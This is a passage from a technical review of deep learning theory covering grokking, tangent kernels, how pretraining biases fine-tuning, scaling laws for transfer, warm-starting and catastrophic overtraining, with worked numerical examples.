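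The results for larger amounts of data also point to stored knowledge. Vyas and colleagues froze the kernels of networks trained on 16,000 and 64,000 examples, then fitted them to training sets of different sizes. The exponents were 0.103 and 0.097, lower than the initial kernel's 0.185.

A kernel can have a low exponent and still have a low error. The researchers found that a kernel fitted to its network's own training set performs about as well as the network, so the first kernel's error should be roughly 5.5% with 16,000 examples. Its exponent then implies an error of about 7.8% with 500 examples and 4.7% with 64,000. A network trained from random weights had errors of 15.0% and 4.1% at those sizes. By this rough estimate, the frozen kernel is much more accurate than the new network with 500 examples but slightly less accurate with 64,000. One would expect this if the kernel contains the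 patterns its network learned from 16,000 images and cannot improve them as more labels arrive.

A trained network may also hold this knowledge outside its kernel. Vyas and colleagues built another model without the tangent kernel, using the second-order term at the trained weights, which describes how the gradients change as the weights move. This model, too, performed about as well as the network. A frozen kernel can therefore match a network without capturing everything the network has learned.

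### Learning that continues after the training data fit

Grokking, the delayed generalisation that Lin studied in an addition task, helps separate faster fitting from better generalisation. If test accuracy rises after training accuracy has reached 100%, faster fitting of the training examples cannot explain the rise.

*Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) attributes the delay between fitting the training data and generalising to a late change in the kernel. The network first fits the training data lazily, using its initial features, and learns a function close to the kernel regression solution for the initial kernel. That function is wrong on new inputs because the kernel's leading patterns don't match the target. The training loss is low by then but not zero, so the weights keep changing. Eventually the features change enough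 for the network to find a function that fits the training data and generalises.

According to Kumar and colleagues, the delay in generalisation requires a poorly matched initial kernel, a network that starts out lazy, and a training set of intermediate size. With too few examples the network never generalises, and with very many its test loss falls along with its training loss. They develop the theory for a two-layer network that learns a polynomial, and report supporting evidence from handwritten digits, one-layer transformers and networks trained to imitate another network. *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (2023) independently analyses the lazy and rich stages and gives quantitative bounds for both.

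During grokking, the overall size of the weights can change as well as the kernel. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) notes that the change in weight size often coincides with sudden generalisation, but that it remains unclear whether one causes the other.

In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) tested whether a network's features stay fixed and then suddenly change, as the name "lazy to rich" can suggest. They separated each network into the representation, which is the activity that feeds into the last layer, and the readout, which is the last layer itself and turns that activity into answers. They trained fully connected networks and transformers on three problems: adding numbers and taking the remainder after division by 113, combining two reorderings of five items, and finding whether three hidden positions in a list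 of 40 signs contain an even or odd number of minus signs.

They measured the representation by its critical dimension, which is the number of randomly chosen directions the activity must be projected onto before a flat boundary can separate the classes at least half the time. A lower number means the classes are easier to tell apart. The critical dimension fell gradually throughout training, so the features were already changing before grokking started. Depending on the task and network, about 20% to 80% of the total drop for training examples, and 5% to 50% for test examples, came before test accuracy began to rise.

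Chou and colleagues computed the part of the tangent kernel that comes from the last layer's weights (the readout) and measured its centred alignment with the correct labels, separately for training and test examples. Before grokking, alignment was much higher on the training examples. In one typical run, the gap was widest around when training accuracy reached 100%, then shrank toward zero as the network generalised. Similar networks that learned without a delay had much smaller gaps. So the readout had fitted the training examples before the representation was good enough to support the general rule.

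A gradual change in the representation is compatible with a sudden rise in accuracy. In the formula for f_new, the model fits the training examples exactly whatever the value of c. Suppose that h is the correct rule, and that the old kernel predicts −0.5 for a new input whose correct label is +1. As c grows, the prediction becomes

(−0.5 + cN) ÷ (1 + cN)

which changes sign when cN passes 0.5. If the old predictions for many inputs have similar sizes, many answers become correct within a short period, even though the kernel has been changing steadily all along. Lin's smooth measurements on a smaller version of the addition task fit this picture.

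Chou and colleagues' results correct the timing in the lazy-to-rich account more than its central idea. The network still fits the training data before its features are good enough, and the features still improve afterwards. Their kernel measurement leaves out the gradients of all earlier layers, so it cannot show how the full tangent kernel changed. They prefer the critical dimension to kernel alignment for tracking features partly because, in a test with two-layer networks, alignment sometimes ranked the amount of feature learning incorrectly.

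They also examined a well-known case of grokking on handwritten digits and concluded that its delay was an artefact of the training method, which multiplies the initial weights by more than four and uses only 1,000 of the 60,000 images. The representation got worse before test accuracy rose. Its critical dimension increased, and a new linear readout trained on the network's activity became less accurate. With ordinary initial weights and more data, both the delay and the damage disappeared. Some of the later improvement may therefore only be recovery from a bad start. Because large initial weights also make a network lazier, a delay produced this way can look like evidence for the lazy-to-rich account.

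## How pretraining changes the bias of later learning, in theory

Pretraining can bias a network toward certain inputs even after the solution it learned in pretraining is gone. Anguita and colleagues calculated the strength of this bias exactly for diagonal linear networks. In their theorem, the penalty for using an input that mattered in pretraining can be almost 40 times smaller than the penalty for using a new one. With different initial weights, the same pretraining leaves no such bias.

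### A network with an exact solution

A diagonal linear network multiplies each input by its own coefficient and adds up the results. Linear regression does the same, but this network makes each coefficient out of four weights:

β = v₊w₊ − v₋w₋

Here w₊ and w₋ are hidden weights, v₊ and v₋ are output weights, and the signs mark the positive and negative pathways. Because the weights multiply one another, the network can train in either the lazy or the rich regime.

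Before pretraining, both pathways have the same hidden weight w₀ and the same output weight v₀, so every coefficient starts at zero. The absolute scale of these weights is c = w₀² + v₀². Their relative scale is r = (w₀² − v₀²) ÷ c, which is negative if the output weights are larger than the hidden weights.

The network then trains until it fits the pretraining data. To erase the answer, Anguita and colleagues set both hidden weights to their sum, h = w₊ + w₋, and both output weights to a chosen value, which is zero in the examples below. Every coefficient is now zero again, but h still depends on the coefficient b that the input had at the end of pretraining:

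h² = c(1 + r) × (1 + √(1 + b²/c²))

Suppose c is 0.001 and r is 0. Then h is about 0.045 for an input that pretraining left unused, and about 1.78 for an input with a pretraining coefficient of 3.16, the value in the paper's standard task. The tangent kernel's strength along an input is s = 2h² at this point. This is 0.004 for the unused input and 6.33 for the used one, so pretraining has changed which functions the network will learn quickly.

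### What a coefficient costs

According to the theorem, fine-tuning with very small steps reaches the list of coefficients with the lowest total penalty among those that fit the new data perfectly. A coefficient z on an input with kernel strength s adds

q(z) = (s/4) × [1 − √(1 + ζ²) + ζ arcsinh(ζ)], where ζ = 2z/s

The inverse hyperbolic sine, arcsinh, is close to ζ when ζ is small and grows like a logarithm when ζ is large.

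For a coefficient of 1 on the unused input, ζ is 500 and arcsinh(ζ) is 6.908, so the penalty is 0.001 × (1 − 500.001 + 3,453.878), or about 2.95. For the same coefficient on the used input, ζ is 0.316 and the penalty is about 0.078, which is about 38 times smaller. A function that gives 37 used inputs a coefficient of 1 each has a total penalty of 2.90, so fine-tuning favors it over a function that gives a single unused input a coefficient of 1, if both fit the data.

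The penalty is the same for z and −z, so an input that had a positive coefficient in pretraining can later take an equally large negative one without a higher penalty. The network is therefore biased toward using that input, but not toward the old rule. It would pass the test of reversed labels that the photograph model with a fixed kernel failed. Anguita and colleagues note that without the resetting step, the network would also be biased toward coefficients with the same sign as before.

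### Reusing old inputs and choosing few of them

The penalty also affects how many inputs the network uses. If doubling a coefficient doubles its penalty, one coefficient of 2 has the same penalty as two coefficients of 1. If doubling it quadruples the penalty, the single coefficient has twice the penalty of the pair, and the network tends to spread its function over many inputs. In the example, raising the coefficient from 1 to 2 multiplies the penalty by 2.2 on the unused input and by 3.9 on the used one. The network therefore tends to use few of the previously unused inputs but to spread its function over many of the used ones.

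Ideally, a network would strongly prefer old inputs and also pick out the few that the new task needs. It can't fully do both. Lippl and Lindsey (2023), in *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning*, introduced two measures that show why:

- The ℓ-order is the percentage by which the penalty rises when the new coefficient grows by 1%. It is 1 for the strongest preference for few inputs and 2 for no such preference.
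- The pretraining dependence is the percentage by which the penalty changes when the old coefficient is 1% larger. It is −1 for the strongest preference for old inputs and 0 for none.

The ideal network would score 1 and −1, for a sum of 0. Lippl and Lindsey proved that the two measures add up to exactly 1 if pretraining starts from weights near zero. Anguita and colleagues extended this to other initial weights and found that the sum lies between 1 and 2. For the used input in the example, the measures are about 1.98 and −0.98, so the preference for old inputs is almost as strong as possible and the preference for few of them is almost absent.

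Anguita and colleagues distinguish four regimes of fine-tuning. The table gives a setting in or near each regime, with values calculated from their penalty for a coefficient of 1.

| Regime | Setting | Penalty on an unused input ÷ penalty on a used one | Effect of doubling the coefficient on a used input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lazy, depends on pretraining | c = 0.001, r = 0 | 38 | penalty × 3.9 |
| Rich, depends on pretraining | c = 0.001, r = −0.99 | 3.3 | penalty × 2.4 |
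| Rich, independent of pretraining | r approaches −1 | approaches 1 | approaches × 2 |
| Lazy, independent of pretraining | c = 100, r = 0 | 1.0 | penalty × 4.0 |

The relative scale matters because pretraining enlarges h by multiplying its starting value, 2w₀. If w₀ is very small compared with v₀, h remains small even for an input with a large coefficient. Fine-tuning then has to grow the weights for old inputs again, and it grows only those that the new task needs. According to Anguita and colleagues, the relative scale has no effect on which function the network learns in pretraining, so two networks can give identical answers after pretraining and still learn different things from the same new data.

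In the last row of the table, c is 100, and the weights are so large that they barely have to change to produce a coefficient of 3.16. The network can learn its pretraining task perfectly while h² changes by only about 0.025%, so pretraining has almost no effect on fine-tuning, which treats all inputs nearly alike. Giving the network large output weights after pretraining has a similar effect, because they make the kernel almost equally strong along every input despite the differences in h.

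### When the changed bias helps and when it hurts

A preference for the inputs that mattered in pretraining helps if the new task uses them too. To measure the effect, Anguita and colleagues simulated networks with 5,000 inputs, of which about 500 mattered for the pretraining task. They predicted the error with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous, and the predictions matched the simulations.

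When the new task used the same inputs as the old one, the lazy, pretraining-dependent regime gave the lowest error. When it used only a small subset of them, the rich, pretraining-dependent regime did best, since the network had to ignore most of the old inputs. When the tasks shared no inputs, the best networks were close to the rich, pretraining-independent regime.

With no overlap, a preference for old inputs is harmful because the penalty favors only inputs that the new label doesn't depend on. Suppose an old input and a new input have the same value in every fine-tuning example, but the label depends on the new one. Under the penalty with c = 0.001 and r = 0, the network gives the old input 99.9% of the total coefficient. It fits the training data perfectly but fails when the two inputs differ. Adding training examples where they differ would solve the problem.

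These results assume that pretraining recovered its own target exactly. With too little pretraining data, the network learns the old task only approximately, and a strong preference for old inputs also preserves its errors. In that case, a negative relative scale could reduce the error even when the tasks overlapped completely, because it let fine-tuning correct the mistakes from pretraining. With very little pretraining data, the relative scale made almost no difference.

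In this model, an old input either matters for the new task or doesn't, but real networks build features that can be partly relevant, such as a detector for dog ears that would need some adjustment for cats. Lippl and Lindsey studied this in networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, which can change direction during fine-tuning. Pretraining helped even when the old and new features were similar but not identical, provided that they had comparable strength in both tasks. But the analysis assumes a penalty on how far the weights move from their pretrained values, so it describes ordinary gradient descent less directly than the theorem for diagonal networks does.

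### A check on image networks

Anguita and colleagues tested whether the same settings matter in ResNet-18. They pretrained it on 98 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, then fine-tuned it to distinguish the remaining two. The main text reports fifty random choices of classes, but the appendix gives thirty runs per plot.

To imitate a negative relative scale, they shrank the initial weights of all but the last stage of the network before pretraining. This improved accuracy after fine-tuning, as the theory predicts for tasks that need only some of the old features. Larger initial weights throughout the network reduced accuracy. Shrinking the final layer after pretraining helped with intermediate amounts of fine-tuning data. In the last stage of the network, these changes also made fine-tuning compress the internal activity into fewer dimensions, nearly all of them inherited from pretraining, as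 one would expect if the network selects among its old features.

The benefit of small early weights also appeared with a different optimiser, with 60 pretraining classes instead of 98, and when the new task was to distinguish two digits in photos of house numbers. Small transformers pretrained on modular arithmetic also generally did better with smaller initial weights in their first layer.

This is decent evidence that the scale of the initial weights affects fine-tuning, but weaker evidence for the theory's explanation. The settings did not always rank in the predicted order, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. The researchers also didn't control how many features the two tasks shared or how many the new task needed, which, according to the theory, determine the best setting. ResNets also rescale the activity in each layer, so shrinking a layer's weights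 acts partly like raising its learning rate.

The experiment also varied the initial weights, not the amount of pretraining. Lippl and Lindsey had earlier divided CIFAR-100 the same way and included networks without pretraining, which needed more examples to match the accuracy of pretrained ones. They found that shrinking all the weights after pretraining improved ResNet-18 further but made a vision transformer worse. They suggest that the transformer was already in the favourable regime, which fits their measurements of its internal activity. But their theory could not have predicted which network would benefit.

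### Pretraining as a prior

Bayesian statistics offers another way to describe the effect of pretraining. A prior is a probability distribution that represents beliefs before seeing new data, and the posterior is that distribution updated with the data. In *Pre-Train Your Loss*, Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2022) proposed using the posterior from pretraining as the prior for the new task. They approximate this posterior with a bell-shaped distribution over the network's weights, centred on the pretrained values. The distribution is wide in directions where the weights can change without harming performance on the pretraining task and narrow in the others.

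Fine-tuning then minimises the usual loss plus a penalty:

penalty = Σⱼ (distance moved along direction j)² ÷ (2aσⱼ²)

Here σⱼ² is the variance of the distribution along direction j, and the factor a widens the whole distribution. As in the diagonal network, pretraining leads to a small penalty on some changes and a large penalty on others. The researchers add this penalty themselves, whereas the penalty in the diagonal network results from gradient descent alone.

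The widening factor is necessary because a large pretraining set makes the posterior very narrow, and certainty about the best weights for one task doesn't justify certainty about the best weights for another. Suppose a weight has a pretrained value of 2, and the new data add a loss of ½(w − 3)². With a prior variance of 0.01, fine-tuning moves the weight only to 2.01. With a variance of 1 it reaches 2.5, and with a variance of 100 it reaches 2.99, so the prior has almost no effect. In the experiments of Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, a prior that was too narrow hurt performance much more than one that was too wide.

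They justify the extra penalty by arguing that ordinary fine-tuning transfers little, because a well-optimised solution should not depend on where training started unless several solutions fit equally well. When the diagonal network has fewer examples than inputs, several solutions do fit equally well, so the one it learns can depend on where training started.

The Bayesian account predicts that a learned prior helps most with an intermediate amount of task data, because the prior hardly matters when there is a lot of data. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues reported results for a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and then trained on 1,000 labelled images from CIFAR-10. Its error was 27% with the learned prior and 36% with ordinary fine-tuning.

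Most of that gap seems to have come from a weak baseline. In *Transfer Learning with Informative Priors*, Harvey, Petrov and Hughes (2024) repeated the comparison and tuned every method separately. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 80.9% accuracy instead of 64%, and the learned prior reached 83.5%, so the gain fell from 9 percentage points to 2.6. Across five data sets with 5 to 300 examples per class, the gain was negligible or negative on two, between 1.5 and 3 points on two others, and above 8 points on photographs of aircraft.

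The evidence better supports the prediction about intermediate amounts of data. Harvey and colleagues found that, on CIFAR-10, the learned prior was worse than ordinary fine-tuning with 10 images, about 2.5 points better with 100 or 1,000, and almost equal with 50,000. On aircraft images, its advantage was about 10 points with 10 images per class and disappeared with 50.

The experiments give less support to the claim that the prior's shape matters. A simple prior that pulls all weights equally toward their pretrained values did about as well as the learned prior overall, and slightly better on the aircraft dataset. Harvey and colleagues also looked for the proposed mechanism, a closer match between the training loss and the test loss. On three random training sets, the learned prior brought the weights closer to a good solution in one case, made little difference in another and did worse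 than ordinary fine-tuning in the third. But they tested only the single best setting of the weights, not the full Bayesian method, which averages the predictions of many settings.

### Fine-tuning with the pretrained kernel

*A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) treats fine-tuning as kernel regression with the pretrained model's tangent kernel. On this account, pretraining sets the model's inductive bias and fine-tuning leaves it unchanged. This would explain why a model with 100 million weights can learn from a few dozen examples without badly overfitting, since the weights only need to change slightly.

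For this to hold in very wide networks, their theorem requires that the pretrained model already be close to solving the new task when the input includes a suitable prompt. To classify a film review, for instance, one can add "It was" and a blank, then compare how likely the model is to fill in "great" or "terrible". This turns the new task into filling in a missing word, which the model learned to do in pretraining. A model with a new output layer with random weights would not meet the condition, because its initial answers would be arbitrary.

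The researchers tested RoBERTa-base, a language model trained to fill in missing words, on 14 tasks with 16 or 64 examples per class. By their count, the kernel reached at least 90% of fine-tuning's performance on 12 tasks. To test whether fine-tuning itself behaved like a kernel method, they also checked that the linearised model recovered at least half of fine-tuning's improvement and that the kernel stayed nearly the same. Eight tasks consistently passed, though the researchers chose the thresholds by hand.

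With 16 examples per class, the kernel classified the sentiment of film reviews with 88.3% accuracy, compared with 89.0% for fine-tuning. On a task that sorts questions by type, the kernel reached 56.0% and fine-tuning reached 80.3%. The prompt for that task was just a colon, which gives the model very little information about what to do. On some tasks, removing the prompt widened the gap between the kernel and fine-tuning from 3 points to as much as 16.

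Malladi and colleagues attribute the failures to poor prompts, but their own results don't entirely fit this explanation. The kernel did poorly on two tasks that ask whether one sentence follows from another, even though the pretrained model did much better than chance on them. It did almost as well as fine-tuning on two related tasks where the pretrained model was close to chance. The kernel's performance evidently depends on more than how near the pretrained model already is to a solution.

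The diagonal network suggests that a fixed kernel describes the reuse of old inputs accurately but greatly exaggerates the difficulty of learning to use new ones. If the kernel could not change during fine-tuning, the penalty for a coefficient z would be half its squared kernel norm, z²/(2s). For a coefficient of 1, this is 0.079 on the used input, close to the true penalty of 0.078, but 125 on the unused input, about 42 times the true penalty of 2.95. The true penalty on the unused input is much smaller because real fine-tuning strengthens the kernel along a new input as the network learns to use it.

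Simulations by Lippl and Lindsey are consistent with this. When the old and new tasks had the same features, kernel regression with the pretrained kernel generalised even better than fine-tuning a ReLU network. When only some of the features were shared, fine-tuning the whole network beat training a new output layer on fixed features.

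## Does more pretraining improve what is learned from the same task data?

More pretraining usually helps a network learn more from a small amount of task data. The benefit shrinks as the task data grow, and in some experiments extra pretraining has made networks worse at the task.

### A fair comparison

The cleanest test is to pretrain copies of one architecture for different lengths of time, then train every copy on the same task data. The after-kernel test with 500 examples was similar, except that the earlier training was on the task itself.

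Even in this design, a better bias is only one possible reason for an improvement. The pretraining data may include some of the task's test examples and their answers. Pretraining may also make optimisation easier, in which case a network trained from random weights would catch up with longer training. The network may also have learned the task's rule during pretraining, which is hard to exclude without something like pretraining on artificial data.

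Many experiments also compare only two amounts of pretraining, none and a lot, so they show whether pretraining helps but not whether more of it would help more.

### Measuring the benefit in task data

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured the benefit of pretraining in units of task data. They trained transformers of many sizes to predict Python code. Some started from random weights, some had first trained on English text, and some had first trained on an equal mix of text and code in other programming languages. For each pretrained model, the researchers worked out how much Python a model of the same size would have needed to reach the same loss from random weights. Subtracting the Python that the pretrained model had actually used gives the effective data transferred, D_T. When Python was scarce, this followed a simple formula:

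D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

Here D_F is the amount of Python used for fine-tuning, in characters, and N is the number of weights, excluding those that encode the vocabulary and word positions. For pretraining on text, k was 19,000 and α was 0.18. For the mix of text and code, k was 210,000 and α was 0.096. β was 0.38 in both cases.

Take a model with 40 million weights, pretrained on text and then fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python. The formula gives

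D_T = 19,000 × 300,000^0.18 × 40,000,000^0.38 ≈ 19,000 × 9.7 × 774 ≈ 142 million characters

so pretraining was worth about 475 times as much Python as the model saw in fine-tuning. Hernandez and colleagues use the same case as an illustration and put the ratio at about 1,000, so the formula can be off by a factor of two for a single model. With the mix of text and code, it gives a ratio of about 1,800.

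The ratio of D_T to fine-tuning data falls quickly as fine-tuning data are added. With 3 million characters of Python, D_T rises to about 215 million, only 72 times the fine-tuning data. Larger models gain more from pretraining, since increasing the number of weights tenfold multiplies D_T by 2.4. With a fixed amount of Python, models trained from random weights eventually stopped improving with size, while pretrained models kept improving.

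Hernandez and colleagues also checked whether the English text had contained some Python. Before any fine-tuning, their larger pretrained models predicted Python about as well as if they had trained on an amount of Python equal to 0.3% of the text. The researchers therefore added that much Python to the text. They reasoned that if the original result had come only from Python already in the text, this equivalent amount of Python should double. It rose 4.5-fold, so they concluded that most of the original effect was transfer from text.

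That check doesn't fully rule out hidden Python as the explanation. The added Python was worth about 3.5 times its own amount. If hidden Python was worth as much per character, it could have produced the original result while making up less than 0.1% of the pretraining data. Even then, most of its value would have come from being combined with English text.

### Adding the amount of pretraining to the formula

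The formula has no term for the length of pretraining, because each model had either a full pretraining run or none. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) uses a formula that does include it:

loss = (G + A × p^−a) × f^−b + E

where p is the number of pretraining tokens plus one, f is the amount of fine-tuning data, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. More pretraining shrinks the term with A but leaves G alone. Solving for the amount of data that a model without pretraining would need shows that pretraining multiplies the task data by

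[(G + A) ÷ (G + A × p^−a)]^(1/b)

This factor has a ceiling of (1 + A/G)^(1/b). If, for illustration, A is three times G, a is 0.25 and b is 0.5, the ceiling is 16. Pretraining on 10,000 tokens then makes each task example worth about 9.5, and pretraining on 100 million tokens makes it worth about 15.

In the newer formula, pretraining effectively multiplies the task data by the same factor however much there is, whereas Hernandez and colleagues found that the factor falls steeply as the amount of task data grows. Both formulas summarize measurements over a limited range, and neither is reliable far outside it.

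Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly applied these measurements in other fields. *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?* (2026) studied models that interpret recordings of the heart, using the idea of effective data transferred. Pretraining reduced the data needed on all six tasks, with the largest reductions on tasks close to the pretraining objective. *Towards Engineering Scaling Laws with Pretraining Data Composition* (2026) used data on jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce. It compared starting from random weights with pretraining on each of four datasets, at twelve model sizes and with five runs of each combination. Pretraining on data enriched with hypothetical physics beyond the standard model lowered the loss at every size, and larger models gained more, as they had with Python.

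*Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) uses effective data transferred to choose the data mixture for fine-tuning. It adds the constraint that data from other domains can't be worth more than the same amount of data from the target domain.

Theorists have begun to explain why such laws hold. *Provable Target Sample Complexity Improvements as Pre-Trained Models Scale* (2026) proposes conditions under which more pretraining data reduces the number of task examples needed. In *Minimax-optimal Scaling Laws in Ridge Regression via Transfer Learning*, Shabanzadeh and Wu (2026) study when pretraining improves the scaling law itself, so that its relative advantage would keep growing as task data are added. They analyze ridge regression, which fits a linear function with a penalty on large coefficients, so their analysis does not cover how a neural network's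 features change during training.

### When training from scratch catches up

A pretrained network can look better than one trained from random weights simply because the second has not finished training. He, Girshick and Dollár (2018) tested this in *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training* using COCO, a collection of about 118,000 training photographs in which people have marked the objects. The networks had to find each object and draw a box around it. Some had first learned to classify ImageNet photographs, and the others started from random weights. The table gives their average precision, a score out of 100 for identifying and locating objects correctly.

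| Training steps on COCO | ResNet-50, random weights | ResNet-50, pretrained | ResNet-101, random weights | ResNet-101, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180,000 | 36.8 | 40.3 | 38.2 | 41.8 |
| 270,000 | 39.5 | 40.8 | 41.0 | 42.3 |
| 360,000 | 40.6 | 40.9 | 41.8 | 42.3 |
| 450,000 | 40.7 | 40.9 | 42.2 | 41.9 |
| 540,000 | 41.3 | 41.1 | 42.7 | 42.2 |

Pretraining seemed to add more than three points after 180,000 steps, a typical length for fine-tuning, but the advantage was gone after 540,000 steps. Pretraining had saved time on the new task without improving the final result. That saving doesn't count the computation used for pretraining, which He and colleagues estimate would roughly cover the extra steps needed without it.

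Pretraining on more images might have helped more, but in earlier work, pretraining on 3,000 times as many images as ImageNet contains improved detection on COCO by only about 1.5 points.

He and colleagues then cut the number of COCO images. To favour pretraining, they tuned the training settings for the pretrained network and used the same settings for the one trained from scratch. With 35,000 images, both scored 36.3. With 10,000 images, the pretrained network scored 26.0 after 60,000 steps, and the one trained from scratch scored 25.9 after 220,000. The pretrained network scored clearly higher with 3,500 images (16.0 against 9.3) and with 1,000 images (9.9 against 3.5).

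With 1,000 images, pretraining improved generalisation rather than only making optimisation easier. The randomly initialised network eventually fitted the training images as well as the pretrained one did, so more training could not have closed the gap in their scores. Tuning its settings raised its score only to 5.4. Pretraining therefore changed which function the network learned from the same images, although this could reflect general knowledge of objects as much as a better way of learning about them.

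The number of objects is a better measure of how much task data there is than the number of images. On the PASCAL VOC dataset, the pretrained network still led 82.7 to 77.6 with 15,000 training images. Kaiming He and colleagues suspect that this is because VOC has fewer object categories and fewer objects per image, about 2.3 compared with 7 in COCO. The object counts support this explanation. The 15,000 VOC images contain about 35,000 marked objects, between the 25,000 in 3,500 COCO images, where pretraining helped a lot, and the 70,000 in 10,000 COCO images, where it didn't.

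### When a head start does harm

When task data is plentiful, a pretrained network can end up performing worse than one trained from random weights. Hernandez and colleagues saw this in their smallest models, which had about a million weights. After pretraining on text, these models could not match models trained only on Python, even with 10 or 100 times the Python needed to bring a model of that size within about 1% of its best loss. The researchers call this ossification. They did not try hard to find training settings that would avoid it, and larger models may behave differently.

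Earlier training can harm a network's accuracy on new data in this way even when the earlier data come from the same task. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2019) trained a ResNet-18 on half of the CIFAR-10 training photographs until it fitted them, then continued training it on all of them. They trained a second network on all of the photographs from random weights. Both networks fitted the full training set equally well, but with the Adam optimiser, the warm-started network classified 74.4% of new photographs correctly, compared with 78.0% for the other. On CIFAR-100 the scores were 35.0% and 41.4%. On house numbers, an easier task, they were nearly equal.

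Even a few epochs of initial training on half of the data lowered the final accuracy. Logistic regression, a linear classifier, was hardly affected. Its loss has a single minimum, so the starting point matters much less. Some combinations of learning rate and batch size removed the gap in the ResNet, but the warm-started network then took as long to train as one with random initial weights. Its final weights also had little correlation with its starting weights, so it seems to have recovered by discarding most of what it learned in the first stage.

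Ash and Adams trace the problem to an imbalance in the gradients. The network already fits the first half of the data, so those examples produce small gradients, while the new examples produce large ones. Their remedy, shrink and perturb, changes every weight before training resumes:

new weight = λ × old weight + a little random noise

where λ is between 0 and 1. In a ReLU network without bias terms or normalisation, shrinking the weights leaves the network's preferred answer for every input the same but makes it less confident. With three layers and λ = 0.6, for example, the scores for each class shrink to 0.6³, or about 22%, of their old size. The old examples then produce sizeable gradients again. When CIFAR-10 images arrived 1,000 at a time, a ResNet with λ = 0.6 did as well as one retrained from random weights at every stage, and trained much faster.

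Ash and Adams used no data augmentation (training on altered copies of images) and no learning-rate schedule, and their networks scored well below what a ResNet-18 can reach on CIFAR-10. The size of the gap may therefore be different with better training methods. But a mismatch between tasks can't have caused the gap, since both halves of the data came from the same source.

### Overtrained language models

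Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, came closer than most to the clean design. They fine-tuned several pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, on the same data. For each checkpoint they chose the learning rate that gave the best result on the fine-tuning task.

The base model kept improving throughout pretraining. But after fine-tuning on Anthropic-HH, a set of conversations used to teach models to follow instructions, the checkpoint with 3 trillion tokens of pretraining scored up to 3% lower on an instruction-following test than the one with 2.3 trillion. It also scored about 2% lower on ARC, a set of science questions. Its overall performance fell to the level of a checkpoint with 1.5 trillion tokens. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining, though the drops were small.

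The drop did not appear in every experiment. When the same checkpoints were taught to answer questions about images, their performance on that task kept improving with more pretraining, although some of their general abilities declined. A larger OLMo model, with 7 billion weights, showed no drop up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining.

Checkpoints from a single pretraining run differ in learning rate as well as in number of tokens. Springer and colleagues therefore pretrained their own models, with 15 million to 90 million weights, on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate to zero by the end of every run. When they added random noise of a fixed size to the weights, the models with more pretraining lost more of their ability to predict ordinary web text. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had the same effect. At first the improvement from extra pretraining was larger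 than this added damage, but eventually the damage was larger.

When Springer and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each amount of pretraining, the damage was less widespread. They fine-tuned the 30-million-weight model on six tasks. Very long pretraining made the model worse at the fine-tuning task for two of them, and worse at predicting web text after fine-tuning for four.

### Forgetting more is different from learning less

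A fine-tuned model may do badly on science questions because fine-tuning has overwritten its general knowledge, even if it has learned the new task well. Only a worse result on the new task would show that extra pretraining had reduced what the model learned from the same task data.

Springer and colleagues' theory mainly explains forgetting. During pretraining, their two-layer linear network learns one feature at a time, starting with the strongest. A feature it hasn't learned by the end of pretraining stays at zero during fine-tuning, while a learned feature can move to the strength that the new task requires. Suppose a feature has strength 0.5 in the pretraining task and 1.5 in the new one. If pretraining stops before the network learns this feature, the loss on the pretraining task includes 0.5², or 0.25. If pretraining continues until the network learns it, that loss disappears, but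 fine-tuning then moves the feature to 1.5 and adds a loss of (1.5 − 0.5)², or 1. The longer pretraining run therefore leaves the network worse at its original task after fine-tuning.

On the new task, however, the network with more pretraining gets the feature exactly right, while the one with less keeps an error of 1.5², or 2.25. In this model, without any penalty on moving the weights, more pretraining always improves what the network learns from the new task, so something else must explain the lower score on instruction-following. One possibility is that following instructions depends on general abilities, which fine-tuning damages more in the later checkpoints.

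### Is the number of tokens to blame?

Two studies from 2026 confirm that later checkpoints often forget more, but cast doubt on whether long pretraining must have this effect. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) attributes the extra forgetting mainly to the falling learning rate. Gradient descent tends to hold the sharpness of the loss near 2/η, where η is the learning rate, so a lower rate lets the weights settle in a sharper region. A small change to the weights then raises the pretraining loss more.

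Rofin and colleagues add evidence about when sharpness increases during pretraining. They estimated sharpness by adding random noise to a model's weights and measuring how much its predictions changed. Springer and colleagues had used a similar test to measure much the same property. In SmolLM3-3B and Apertus 8B, whose learning rates stayed constant for most of pretraining, estimated sharpness was flat until the learning rate began to fall, then rose steeply. When Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints of SmolLM3-3B, forgetting jumped at the same point in pretraining.

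Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational, and the final learning rate alone can't easily explain the controlled experiments by Springer and colleagues. All of the models in those experiments ended with a learning rate of zero, yet the ones trained on more tokens were more sensitive. A longer run with the same shape of schedule spends more steps at low learning rates, however, so the experiments don't fully separate the effect of more tokens from the effect of the learning rate. Rofin and colleagues don't report how well their models did on new examples of the fine-tuning task, so their results concern only forgetting.

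Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, a group that shares several members with the original study, tried to prevent the sensitivity. They used sharpness-aware minimisation, or SAM, which at each step finds a nearby change to the weights that raises the loss and then computes the gradient from there. This steers training toward regions where small changes matter little. To a good approximation, the damage that fine-tuning does to the original abilities is

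½ × (distance moved)² × curvature in the direction of the move

so halving the curvature halves the damage from the same move.

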